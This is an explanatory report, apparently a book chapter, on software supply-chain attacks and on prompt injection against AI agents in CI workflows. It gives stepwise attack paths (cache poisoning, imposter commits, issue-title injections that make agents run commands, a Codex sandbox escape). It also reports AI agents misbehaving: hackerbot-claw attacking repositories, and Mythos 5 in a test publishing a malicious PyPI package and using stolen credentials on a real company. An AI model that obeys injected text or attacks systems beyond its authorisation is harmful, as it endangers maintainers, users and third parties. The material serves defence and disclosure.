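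The attackers called the third series "Mini Shai-Hulud". heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket dates its start to 29 April 2026 and suspects TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on Trivy. Early targets included packages related to the business software company SAP. The worm reached TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications, on 11 May.

By the next day the worm had spread to at least 169 packages and 373 versions, according to counts by Aikido and the security company Snyk reported in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). Two organisations accounted for 63 per cent of those packages, with 42 belonging to TanStack and 65 to the automation company UiPath. A package count can therefore make the number of separate break-ins look much higher than it was. Other victims included Mistral AI, a developer of language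 models, whose packages the worm infected on both npm and PyPI.

This version could also wipe a machine if its owner revoked the stolen token. Revoking tokens immediately is otherwise standard advice, and Socket recommends it in the action list quoted by heise online. Someone who finds this worm on a laptop should disconnect and isolate it before revoking the token.

The worm returned on 19 May in packages from AntV, a set of charting tools from the Chinese company Alibaba, and in dozens of other packages. One of them, timeago.js, had 1.5 million weekly downloads, according to *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026). *How a Trojan VS Code Extension Brought Down GitHub* (OX Security, 2026) reports more than 320 packages in the renewed wave. In early August, another wave began with a compromised GitHub account and reached hundreds of packages, according to *GitHub Account Breach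 Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026). npm 12, which blocks install scripts, had been released only a few weeks earlier.

| Wave | Packages | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | More than 500 | Automatic spread from one maintainer's packages to another's |
| November 2025 | About 800 | Ran earlier in the installation; could delete the user's files |
| 11 to 12 May 2026 | At least 169 | Infected both npm and PyPI; published with valid provenance |
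| 19 May 2026 | More than 320 | Entered through a different group of packages |
| August 2026 | Hundreds | Entered through a compromised GitHub account |

The time a wave stayed online has to be measured separately for each package, because new packages were infected as the wave spread. One victim installed a malicious version of a TanStack package 77 minutes after the attacker published it, so that version was online for at least that long.

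### How TanStack's failed builds published 84 versions

TanStack used trusted publishing, so it had no npm token for the attacker to steal from its pipeline. He got in by combining several of the CI weaknesses that could have threatened `datewick`. TanStack's own account, republished as traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the sequence for 11 May, in UTC:

1. At 11:11, the attacker put malicious code into a pull request. A `pull_request_target` workflow that measured the size of the finished library built his version of the code.
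2. At 11:29, that job saved an altered copy of the dependencies to the cache, under the key that the release workflow would look for.
3. At 11:31, he changed the pull request so that it contained no changes at all, then closed it.
4. At 19:15, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix. The release workflow started and restored the altered dependencies.
5. At 19:20, the malicious code took an identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish straight to npm. A second release run did the same at 19:26.

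The developer who wrote the size-measuring workflow had seen the danger of running contributors' code. He ran it in a separate job with a read-only token, but that didn't protect the cache.

The malicious code also broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs skipped their normal publishing step and were marked as failures, but the code still published 84 versions of 42 packages to npm. A maintainer who glanced at the list of runs would have concluded that nothing had been published. TanStack says that its publish workflow "was not compromised", which is true of the workflow file, but malicious code ran on the runner and published the packages from there.

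Each malicious version listed a dependency on a commit that seemed to come from TanStack's own GitHub repository but came from a fork. This was an imposter commit referenced by a package instead of a workflow. The attacker also listed "claude" as the author of the commit in the pull request. TanStack says that the attacker made up this identity and that Anthropic's model was not involved. As more projects accept commits from AI agents, such a name probably attracts less attention than an unknown person's would.

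An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the releases, before anyone at TanStack had noticed. TanStack considers itself lucky that the attacker broke the tests and reused a published script, because both made the attack easier to spot. TanStack couldn't remove most of the packages itself, since npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on. It marked them as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't block installation, and asked npm to take down the files.

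### From TanStack to GitHub's own repositories

At 20:43 that evening, a contributor to Nx installed one of the bad TanStack packages while working on an unrelated project, according to Hsu's *Postmortem*, another account by Nx. The project had a seven-day cooldown, a rule that blocks a new release from being installed until it has been public for that long. The package was 77 minutes old, so the cooldown should have blocked it. But the project required an old version of pnpm, an alternative to npm, and that version didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning.

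Within a minute, the attacker was using the contributor's GitHub token to push a workflow that could collect Nx's secrets. The attacker also deleted workflow runs. TanStack published its security advisory that night. Nx checked its own repositories and found them clean, but didn't realise that one of its people had installed the package elsewhere. Nx's audit log recorded the deletions, but nobody was monitoring it.

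On 18 May, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Any core contributor could release the extension without a second person's approval. Nx had started requiring that approval for its main packages but had missed this repository. A maintainer noticed the release only because Microsoft's extension store sent him a routine email about it that he wasn't expecting.

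Hsu writes in the summary that the extension was in Microsoft's store for about 11 minutes, but the timeline in the same document shows 17 minutes from upload to removal, 11 of them after the email arrived. The extension stayed up for 36 minutes on Open VSX, a separate store for editors related to VS Code. Nobody thought to check there at first because Open VSX doesn't send such emails.

The number of victims is less certain. Microsoft recorded 28 installations and Open VSX 41 downloads, but Nx counted about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One computer may activate an extension many times, and Microsoft's figure may leave out automatic updates. Nx and Microsoft were still trying to reconcile the figures when Nx published its account. Nx advised anyone who had automatic updates on during the incident to assume that the attacker had their credentials.

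TeamPCP reached GitHub's internal repositories through an employee's computer that had the extension installed. GitHub later confirmed that the extension was Nx Console, according to ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026). The attackers had gone from a pull request at TanStack to the company that runs GitHub Actions in about a week, through one developer's laptop and one unguarded release process. The poisoned extension was in two extension stores for less than an hour, so neither the time online nor the number of installations is a good guide to the damage.

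TanStack's packages also led to a break-in at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the attackers reached only the company's GitHub environment and not its customers' systems.

### The false meeting behind the axios release

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attack on axios began, six weeks before the one on TanStack. Someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, plausible colleagues and links to the company's posts. The attackers then arranged a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was related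 to the meeting software, and gave the attackers remote control of his machine.

Early on 31 March 2026, about two weeks after first contacting the maintainer, the attackers used his npm login to publish two malicious versions of axios. Both versions left axios's source code unchanged but listed a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose install script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. The attackers had published an earlier version of that dependency the day before.

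| Time (UTC), 31 March | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 00:21 | The attackers publish axios 1.14.1 |
| About 01:00 | They publish 0.30.4; users start to report the attack, and the attackers delete the reports |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer proposes marking the versions as deprecated and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

The attackers could delete the reports because they also controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account. According to Datadog Security Labs, the second maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so he couldn't remove its access or stop the attackers from reversing his fixes. Projects often give one person more power than everyone else, and here this left the other maintainers dependent on npm's staff in the middle of the night.

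The attackers could publish axios releases without using its CI pipeline because npm still accepted releases from the maintainer's own login. This was possible even though, according to VentureBeat, axios "had adopted every defense the security community recommended". The attackers also changed the email address on the maintainer's account, a change that would now trigger npm's 72-hour read-only period.

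Automated detection was quick but didn't stop the attack. Socket flagged the malicious dependency after six minutes, according to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*, but nothing in npm acted on the warning. The security company Huntress saw its first infection 89 seconds after the release and later confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its customers, VentureBeat reports.

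The total is unknown. At 100 million downloads a week, spread evenly, axios would have about 1.7 million downloads in 2 hours and 54 minutes. That is an upper limit, and probably far too high, because many of those downloads would have been of older versions specified in lockfiles. Huntress's figure is a minimum because it covers only one company's customers.

#### Attribution to North Korea

Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the attack to UNC1069, Google's name for a North Korea-linked group that steals money. Their main evidence is the backdoor, which looks like a newer version of one that Google had already linked to the group. Both backdoors contact their server in the same pattern, send the same unusual text to identify themselves and save files in the same temporary folders. A VPN machine that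 the group had used before also connected to the server used in the attack.

None of this evidence is conclusive alone, because criminals can copy one another's code or share a VPN. Together, the details make a fairly strong case, although it depends on whether Google correctly identified the earlier backdoor's owner. The maintainer's experience adds some support, because he recognised the fake company and meeting in an earlier Google description of how UNC1069 approaches its targets. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon linked a North Korean group to the wider surge in attacks on open-source software.

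### OpenAI's signing keys

The axios and TanStack attacks both reached OpenAI, and each time the company had to replace the certificates with which it signs its applications.

The OpenAI macOS signing workflow that ran the malicious axios release had access to the signing certificate and to the material used for notarization, Apple's scan of an application before users can open it normally. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, because of when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate, but OpenAI still replaced it.

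OpenAI stopped new notarizations with the old certificate, so macOS would by default block a fake application signed with it, though a user could override the block manually. It gave users about four weeks to update rather than revoking the certificate at once, because revocation then might have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine copies of ChatGPT.

OpenAI identified two causes, and the lack of a cooldown seems more important than the movable tag. Pinning the action might not have stopped it from downloading a new package, but even a one-day cooldown would have blocked a version that npm removed within three hours.

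OpenAI then began introducing cooldowns and provenance checks across the company. It hadn't finished when the malicious TanStack packages appeared six weeks later, and two employees' computers installed one of them because they didn't have the new settings yet. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware used the employees' access to copy credentials from a limited number of internal repositories.

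| | Axios | TanStack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the malware ran | A macOS signing workflow | Two employees' computers |
| Signing keys within reach | macOS | macOS, Windows, iOS and Android |
| What OpenAI found | The certificate was probably not stolen | The attackers took some credentials; no sign of misuse |
| Deadline for Mac users to update | 8 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

The second incident exposed more keys, although it didn't touch the signing process. OpenAI had kept signing certificates in some of its source repositories, so anyone who could read those repositories could copy the certificates. The company doesn't say whether the stolen credentials included certificates. In both incidents, it found no malicious software signed with its keys and no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its products. These are the company's own findings, though it hired an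 outside forensics firm for both investigations.

### GHAPPIER's valid provenance

By September 2026, trusted publishing and provenance were common enough that attackers regularly had to deal with them. The security company CloudSEK investigated a malicious release of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a package that connects AI models to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). CloudSEK named the malware GHAPPIER. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the company's report.

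On 9 September, an attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account for 105 minutes. The account could push to the default branch, so the attacker changed three lines of the release workflow to make it run on every push. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without human involvement. The first release was faulty and couldn't be installed. The second worked and was the newest version on npm for just under 36 minutes.

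The real workflow built this release from the real repository, so it had valid provenance and would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub or npm, since the attacker needed only push permission to publish.

npm 12's block on install scripts wouldn't have helped either, because the malware didn't run during installation. It started when someone launched the MCP server, and then gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Anyone who installed the package but never launched the server was safe.

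CloudSEK doesn't know how the attacker got into the account, but suspects that a malicious package or editor extension had infected the maintainer's computer. It found related files in at least 65 public repositories. One matched PolinRider, a campaign that other researchers attribute to North Korea, though CloudSEK's own check didn't confirm the link. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation.

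GHAPPIER's provenance record was still useful to investigators because it identified the attacker's own commit, whereas the records of TanStack's malicious releases had pointed to harmless commits. Anyone who followed GHAPPIER's record could see what the attacker had changed, if they noticed the one line added to a 99-kilobyte file. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes a release workflow's triggers. Here, such an alert would have given the maintainer 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish unattended.

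## Attack paths demonstrated by security researchers

Researchers who find an attack path before criminals use it can describe every step and distinguish the steps they carried out from those they only argued would work. Investigators of a real attack have to work from whatever logs the attacker left behind.

### From a side repository to Angular

On 10 December 2025, the developers of Angular, Google's web application framework, added a small workflow to `angular/dev-infra`, a side repository for the project's shared automation. The workflow only printed some details of each pull request and a list of files. It had a read-only token and no secrets, and it pinned the one action it called to a full commit hash. But it ran on `pull_request_target` and copied the contributor's branch name into a shell command, so anyone with a GitHub account could run commands in it.

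An automated search run by the security researcher Adnan Khan flagged the workflow, and he reported it on 11 December. Khan, in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, says that he carried out the first three steps of the path himself:

1. He opened a pull request from a fork with commands in the branch name, and the workflow ran them.
2. The commands replaced the dependencies in the repository's cache with altered copies.
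3. A scheduled workflow restored those copies, which sent him the access token of `angular-robot`, the bot account that proposes updates to Angular's dependencies.

Three weeks earlier, GitHub had unintentionally made the second step easier when it began deleting old cache entries as soon as a repository exceeded its storage limit, instead of about once a day. An attacker could then push out the genuine entries and replace them within a single run.

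The stolen token was less powerful than it looked, because in the main Angular repository the bot could change labels but not code. Testing the rest of the path would have meant tampering with the real project, so Khan described it instead:

4. The attacker waits until the bot proposes a new version of an action and the maintainers approve the pull request.
5. Before they merge it, he uses the bot's token to replace the approved commit with one that refers to an imposter commit.
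6. After the merge, the malicious action runs in the main repository's CI and takes the private key of an app with administrative rights there.
7. With that key, he turns off the branch protections and changes Angular's code.

Angular's automation normally cancelled approvals when someone changed a pull request, but it exempted some bots, including this one. Without the exemption, step 5 would have sent the pull request back for review. The attack also requires a maintainer to merge the pull request without noticing a change to a 40-character hash, which seems easy to miss.

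Google disabled the workflow the day after the report and marked the flaw as fixed on 21 December. In January 2026, Google classed the report under its reward programme as a supply-chain compromise of a flagship project and paid Khan $31,337. He published his account on 3 March. The award means Google found the whole path believable, although nobody had tested the last four steps.

The developers had followed most of the usual advice, and almost nobody would have objected to their workflow a few years earlier. Khan says that before he published his research on cache poisoning in 2024, most developers, including him, thought it was safe to run strangers' code in a job with a read-only token and no secrets.

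### Abandoned repository names on npm

The trusted-publishing flaw that became public in October 2026 didn't require a weak workflow. The security company Bloom Security found that an attacker could publish new versions of someone else's npm package by registering a repository name that its maintainer had given up:

1. A maintainer tells npm that a certain GitHub repository may publish her package, but doesn't publish anything from it.
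2. She renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
3. The attacker creates a repository with that name and adds a workflow file with the expected filename.
4. His workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, and npm accepts it because the names match.

GitHub's tokens also contain permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner, which would have exposed the switch, but npm didn't check them. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package and repositories that its own researchers controlled, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). The resulting release had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Since that repository had the maintainer's old name, a user who checked the provenance might have found nothing odd.

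The accounts differ on which packages were at risk. Zorz says the flaw affected any authorised repository whose name became free. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds the condition in step 1, that the repository had never published the package. The narrower version is probably right, because it comes from Bloom's own disclosure, which says npm relied on the name only until the first release. Zorz doesn't say whether GitHub's fix covers packages that had already used trusted publishing. If Bloom is right, they didn't need it, because npm had already tied them to the permanent ID.

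Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together get over a million downloads a month. Axios gets about that many in two hours, so most of the exposed packages must be small, although a small package can be a dependency of a popular one. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the packages. This shows that people still use them, but it isn't evidence of an attack, and Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

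Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it last received a reply on 8 July and that GitHub left six further messages unanswered. On 2 October, 118 days after the report, GitHub announced the two-day limit on unused configurations. npm, which already rejected identity tokens from `pull_request_target` workflows, also stopped accepting them from workflows triggered by comments.

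During those two days, the name still seems to be the only thing that identifies the repository. npm warns that it doesn't verify a configuration when a maintainer saves it. If she mistypes the repository's name, she may authorise whoever owns the repository with that name or, if none exists, whoever registers it first.

### Why prompt injection works in CI

An AI agent in a CI workflow reads text that anyone can write, and it has access to tools that only maintainers should use. When someone opens an issue on `datewick`, the language model receives the issue in the same input as the maintainers' instructions. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run, and the workflow executes it with the job's permissions. GitHub checks whether the job is allowed to take that action, but it cannot check whether the action came from the maintainers' instructions or from the issue.

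Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider gets it to use authority that the outsider lacks. The problem is older than AI, but an outsider can misuse an ordinary program this way only through a specific flaw, which a developer can find and repair. An AI agent is designed to decide what to do next by interpreting free text, so an outsider can misdirect it through that text without such a flaw.

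Vaughan (2026), who writes about using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, cites a rule of thumb from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The rule is that an agent's workflow should never combine input from outsiders, sensitive credentials and tools that can change things. These are close to the three conditions that make any privileged trigger dangerous. Vaughan says that any two of the three are defensible. The test is useful, but Angular's workflow would have passed it, because the workflow processed outside input and ran commands but held no secrets. It did have write access to a shared cache, which few people would have listed as a sensitive credential. A maintainer who applies the rule therefore has to count write access to anything that a later, more trusted job will read.

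Prompt injection doesn't always succeed. In early 2026 an attempt by hackerbot-claw, the agent that attacked Trivy, failed against a reviewer based on Anthropic's model Claude. But an outsider needs only one success and can open as many issues as they like.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude responded to new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. The workflow inserted the issue title directly into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands on the runner, so an attacker could write a title that got Claude to run any command they chose (Willison, 2026).

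The maintainers had restricted the workflow token, and the only secret in the job was the key for the language model. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from there to the tokens that published Cline:

1. He opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a package before it continues.
2. The package comes from an imposter commit that seems to belong to Cline's repository. Its install script runs immediately, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
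3. The script poisons the cache that the nightly release uses.
4. At about two in the morning UTC, the nightly release restores the altered files, which send him the tokens for npm, Microsoft's extension store and Open VSX.

`datewick` had all the parts of this path until June 2026, when GitHub restricted the cache.

Cline's production releases required a maintainer's approval and didn't use the cache, but the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. This was possible because the two extension stores issue tokens for a publisher rather than for a single extension, and because Cline used the same npm package for nightly and production releases.

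Khan tested the injection on his own copy of the repository with his own language model key, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January and tried for the next five weeks to reach Cline, but received only a ticket number.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
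| 8 and 18 January | He writes to a Cline developer and to the chief executive, and neither replies |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in a way that suggests cache poisoning |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and gets only a ticket number |
| 9 February | He publishes the flaw; Cline removes the triage workflow and starts using release builds without a cache |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline; he passes this on |
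| 11 February | Cline says that it has revoked all the old tokens and that users don't need to do anything |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, and seven minutes later it marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. In the letter of 11 February, the company backed its assurance with an audit of every release up to 9 February, including 41 versions on npm. The audit was a sensible way to check for past token misuse, but it couldn't show whether a stolen token was still valid. The sender of the anonymous message had raised that question, and Cline could have answered it by trying the exposed token. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

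Version 2.3.0 was the newest release for about eight hours. Its only change from the previous version was an added install script that put OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. The figure in Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* is better read as about 4,000 downloads, since some were probably CI jobs or automated copies and one machine can download a package twice. Users were lucky that OpenClaw is a real product and not malware, because the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

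#### What remains unconfirmed

Nobody has established who took the token or how. Khan presumes that the person who published version 2.3.0 had exploited the triage workflow. There is some evidence for this, because the failed nightly runs showed a symptom typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released for demonstrating cache poisoning. Someone had therefore probably altered the cache before 3 February. But the symptom doesn't show how that person first got in, and Khan says only that the triage workflow was the most obvious route. He doesn't know whether the person behind those runs was a criminal or another researcher. A Socket report listed in the AI Incident Database also calls the cache poisoning "suspected".

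Other accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. The release did come eight days later, but Cline had removed the workflow on the day of disclosure, so anyone who got the token through it must have done so before then. Grith says the attacker found Khan's demonstration in his test repository and used it against Cline, which is possible but unconfirmed. Grith also says Cline discovered the mistake with the token on 11 February and replaced its credentials again, but Cline's own letter says the exposed token stayed active until the release on 17 February.

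### The same pattern at other companies

Cline's maintainers gave their agent far more access than it needed, but researchers have found similar attack paths through agents that AI companies themselves built or ran.

In April 2026, researchers published an attack called "Comment and Control", which used pull-request titles, issues and comments to hijack three agents: Anthropic's security-review action, Google's Gemini CLI action and GitHub's Copilot agent. An attacker needed only an ordinary GitHub account to obtain the credentials in the agent's job. The agents posted those credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could read them without running a server. All three companies paid rewards for the reports.

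In a later post, Vaughan (2026) describes GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026. It affected GitHub's system for running AI agents in workflows. A single sentence in a public issue could lead the agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. An agent without publishing rights may still be worth attacking if it can read one repository and write in another.

An agent can also create the weakness that an attacker exploits. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack in which an outsider writes a reasonable feature request and a maintainer assigns it to GitHub Copilot. The request contains further instructions that the maintainer can't see, even in the raw text returned by GitHub's API, so reading the issue before assigning it doesn't help. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and adds a flaw to the project's CI that the outsider can trigger from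 their own account.

#### The Codex release path

The longest of these paths led towards the npm package for Codex, which developers download millions of times a month. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, published it on 11 November with OpenAI's permission. They work for the security company Depi. OpenAI had a workflow in which Codex read new issues in its public repository and suggested labels, which is the same chore that `datewick` gives its agent. The path had five stages:

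1. An outsider opens an issue that contains a prompt injection.
2. Codex runs his commands inside its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep them away from the rest of the runner.
3. The commands get out of the sandbox through a debugging connection in the machine's temporary folder.
4. They read secrets from the memory of a process outside the sandbox.
5. They poison a cache, which opens the way to the next release of the package.

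Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, says that the secrets in the fourth stage included GitHub tokens.

Codex was better defended than Cline's agent, which had no sandbox. In July, Vaughan had singled out OpenAI's action for running Codex as taking a structurally different approach to security from its competitors'. The sandbox made the attack harder. Worty and Madder had to escape it and then work through the memory of a running program, whereas at Cline an issue title was enough to run commands directly on the runner. But one poorly guarded opening can defeat a sandbox on a shared machine, and this sandbox had one in a folder that many programs use.

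Worty and Madder say they gained control over what could be published as the official package, but they stopped before altering a release. The last stage may no longer work, because the restriction GitHub placed on caches in June 2026 should block it. They had been working together for about six months when they published, so they may have tested the path before the restriction. Alternatively, the stolen tokens may have let them bypass it.

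### How common such paths are

These cases don't show how many projects have similar weaknesses. Researchers look at famous projects, partly because those pay rewards, and rarely publish searches that found nothing. Bloom's figure of 1,500 packages comes closest to a measurement, but it covers only one flaw in one registry.

Rewards also influence how researchers describe a flaw. Khan says he would have received nothing for Angular if he had only shown that he could print a line of text in an unimportant workflow. He advises other researchers to take the credential and follow it as far as the rules allow, because otherwise they are "leaving money on the table". The published cases are therefore likely to be worse than a typical flaw. But a company that sees only the first step may wrongly dismiss the report, as Google might have done with a workflow that had no secrets.

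Dismissed warnings are harder to count. Depi says its platform had automatically flagged the Codex workflow, but its customers thought the finding was a false alarm because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable. Depi sells the platform, so it benefits from this account. Still, Trivy's maintainers left unfixed a flaw that BoostSecurity says its scanner had identified months earlier, and Cline had an accurate report in its inbox for 39 days.

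### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Cline is the best test of this question because the dates of the private reports, the publication and the attack are known. Publication clearly got the flaw fixed. Private messages sent since 1 January had achieved nothing, but Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes of Khan's post, according to Grith. In the post, Khan also told users to turn off automatic updates, which they had no reason to do while the flaw was secret.

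The post probably did not lead to the theft. An attacker using this route had to open an issue, poison the cache and then wait for the nightly release, which would rarely all happen within 30 minutes. The suspicious runs had also begun nine days earlier. Publication might have prompted someone who already held the token to use it before Cline revoked it, but Cline could have prevented that by deleting the right token.

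Earlier publications are harder to defend. Aikido had already described the type of misconfiguration that Cline had, and Khan's Cacheract automated the cache poisoning. If the person behind the suspicious runs used Cacheract, as the failures suggest, a researcher's tool helped with a real intrusion. Maintainers can learn what to remove from their workflows from a description of the flaw. Releasing a finished tool helps them little more, but it saves an attacker days of work. Khan may have needed the tool to convince Google that Angular was at risk, but he could have used it for that without releasing it.

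If Khan had published after two weeks, Cline would probably have removed the workflow before the suspicious runs began. Many researchers give a vendor 90 days before they publish, and under that rule the workflow could have stayed open to attack until 1 April.

The npm flaw is a reason not to apply a short deadline everywhere. Cline could fix its workflow by deleting a file, whereas only GitHub could change how npm checked repositories. If Bloom had published in June, attackers could have started registering abandoned names the same day. Maintainers could have protected themselves by deleting unused configurations, but those most at risk had set up trusted publishing, never used it and then moved their repository. They were probably not following news about the feature.

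## Incidents in which an AI agent carried out the attack

Khan found Angular's weak workflow with an automated search and reported it. On 21 February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began a similar search and attacked the repositories it found. On its profile, the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations.

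### hackerbot-claw

The account was active for ten days, opened at least 12 pull requests and attacked at least seven repositories. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reconstructs the campaign mainly from public build logs. Sharma works for StepSecurity, whose monitoring tool the article advertises, but anyone could have read the same logs.

All but one of the attacks tried to get a CI job to download and run the same script.

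| Target | Method | Evidence that the attack worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Altered a script that a `pull_request_target` workflow ran | The step succeeded, and one run took over five minutes |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Altered a script, then started the workflow with a comment | The step that ran the script succeeded |
| A Microsoft repository | Put a command in a branch name | A step that should take milliseconds took 2 minutes 38 seconds |
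| A Datadog scanner | Put commands in file names | A pause of about two and a half minutes |
| Trivy | Altered a setup step that a `pull_request_target` workflow ran | The command appears in the log, and someone used a stolen token 19 minutes later |
| RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust | Put a command in a branch name | Sharma counts it as a success |
| ambient-code's platform | Replaced the instructions for an AI reviewer | None; the reviewer refused |

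Sharma counts at least four successful attacks in the introduction but at least six later in the article. The lower figure probably dates from before an update to the article, when Trivy's repository was offline and its logs were missing. Six matches the table, but it includes the Microsoft and Datadog cases, where the evidence of success is unexplained pauses in a log. Datadog fixed its workflows within nine hours, which suggests it also believed the attack had worked, though it would have had good reason to fix them even if the attack had failed.

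Running code on a runner didn't always give the account anything useful. At awesome-go it obtained a workflow token that could write to the repository, but the repository stayed intact. At Trivy it obtained a personal access token and pushed a message saying it had revoked an overpowered token and the project was now safe. According to Aqua Security's disclosure, someone also used that token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to Trivy's extension on Open VSX. Those actions are hard to reconcile with security research. Trivy then didn't fully replace its credentials, which left it open to the larger attack in March.

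#### Evidence of autonomy

The claim that hackerbot-claw worked by itself comes mostly from the account's own page. The page describes an agent that loads an index of 47 weakness patterns, scans repositories, checks its findings and attacks. The account's activity log listed five successful sessions in two days. The attacks are consistent with the claim, since the account used several techniques in quick succession. At awesome-go, it opened six pull requests in 18 hours and changed its approach until one worked.

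However, a person with a good script could have done all of this. It's also possible that a person chose the targets and an AI model wrote the code. The attacker in the TanStack incident invented a "claude" identity for a commit, so such a label is weak evidence. An AI agent probably did much of the work, but the public evidence doesn't show how much a person directed it or confirm which model it used.

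#### The reviewer that refused

In its attack on ambient-code's platform, hackerbot-claw targeted another AI agent. The project's workflow used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests according to project instructions in a file called `CLAUDE.md`. In its pull request, hackerbot-claw replaced that file with instructions for Claude to add a line to the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

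The workflow was badly exposed because it ran on `pull_request_target`, fetched the contributor's files, held a token that could write to the repository and let any GitHub user start it. But the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised hackerbot-claw's instructions as an attack and posted a warning instead of following them. hackerbot-claw tried again with instructions disguised as review guidelines, and Claude refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

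The workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it couldn't have committed the change even if it had obeyed. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have misled a busy maintainer. Two refusals are weak evidence that a model will refuse in general, because text from outsiders misled Claude in all of Khan's tests of Cline's workflow.

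### How Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had begun searching its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that agents in an OpenAI test had misused an internal package service to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of Anthropic's three incidents was a supply-chain attack by Claude Mythos 5, a model it offers only to selected partners.

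Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise, had misunderstood each other. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

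In the exercise, the model found instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the company to install it. This resembles dependency confusion, except that there was no private package to imitate. Anthropic thinks it may have been the intended solution, which would have been harmless with a simulated registry.

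A later analysis by Anthropic, published on 9 September, numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881:

| Actions | What the model did |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | Reached the internet with credentials it had found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 81–82 | Considered whether PyPI was real and decided that it wasn't |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers, because it needed an address to register on PyPI |
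| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number to register an email address, and for money to pay for one |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company |
| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on another malicious package until the session timed out |

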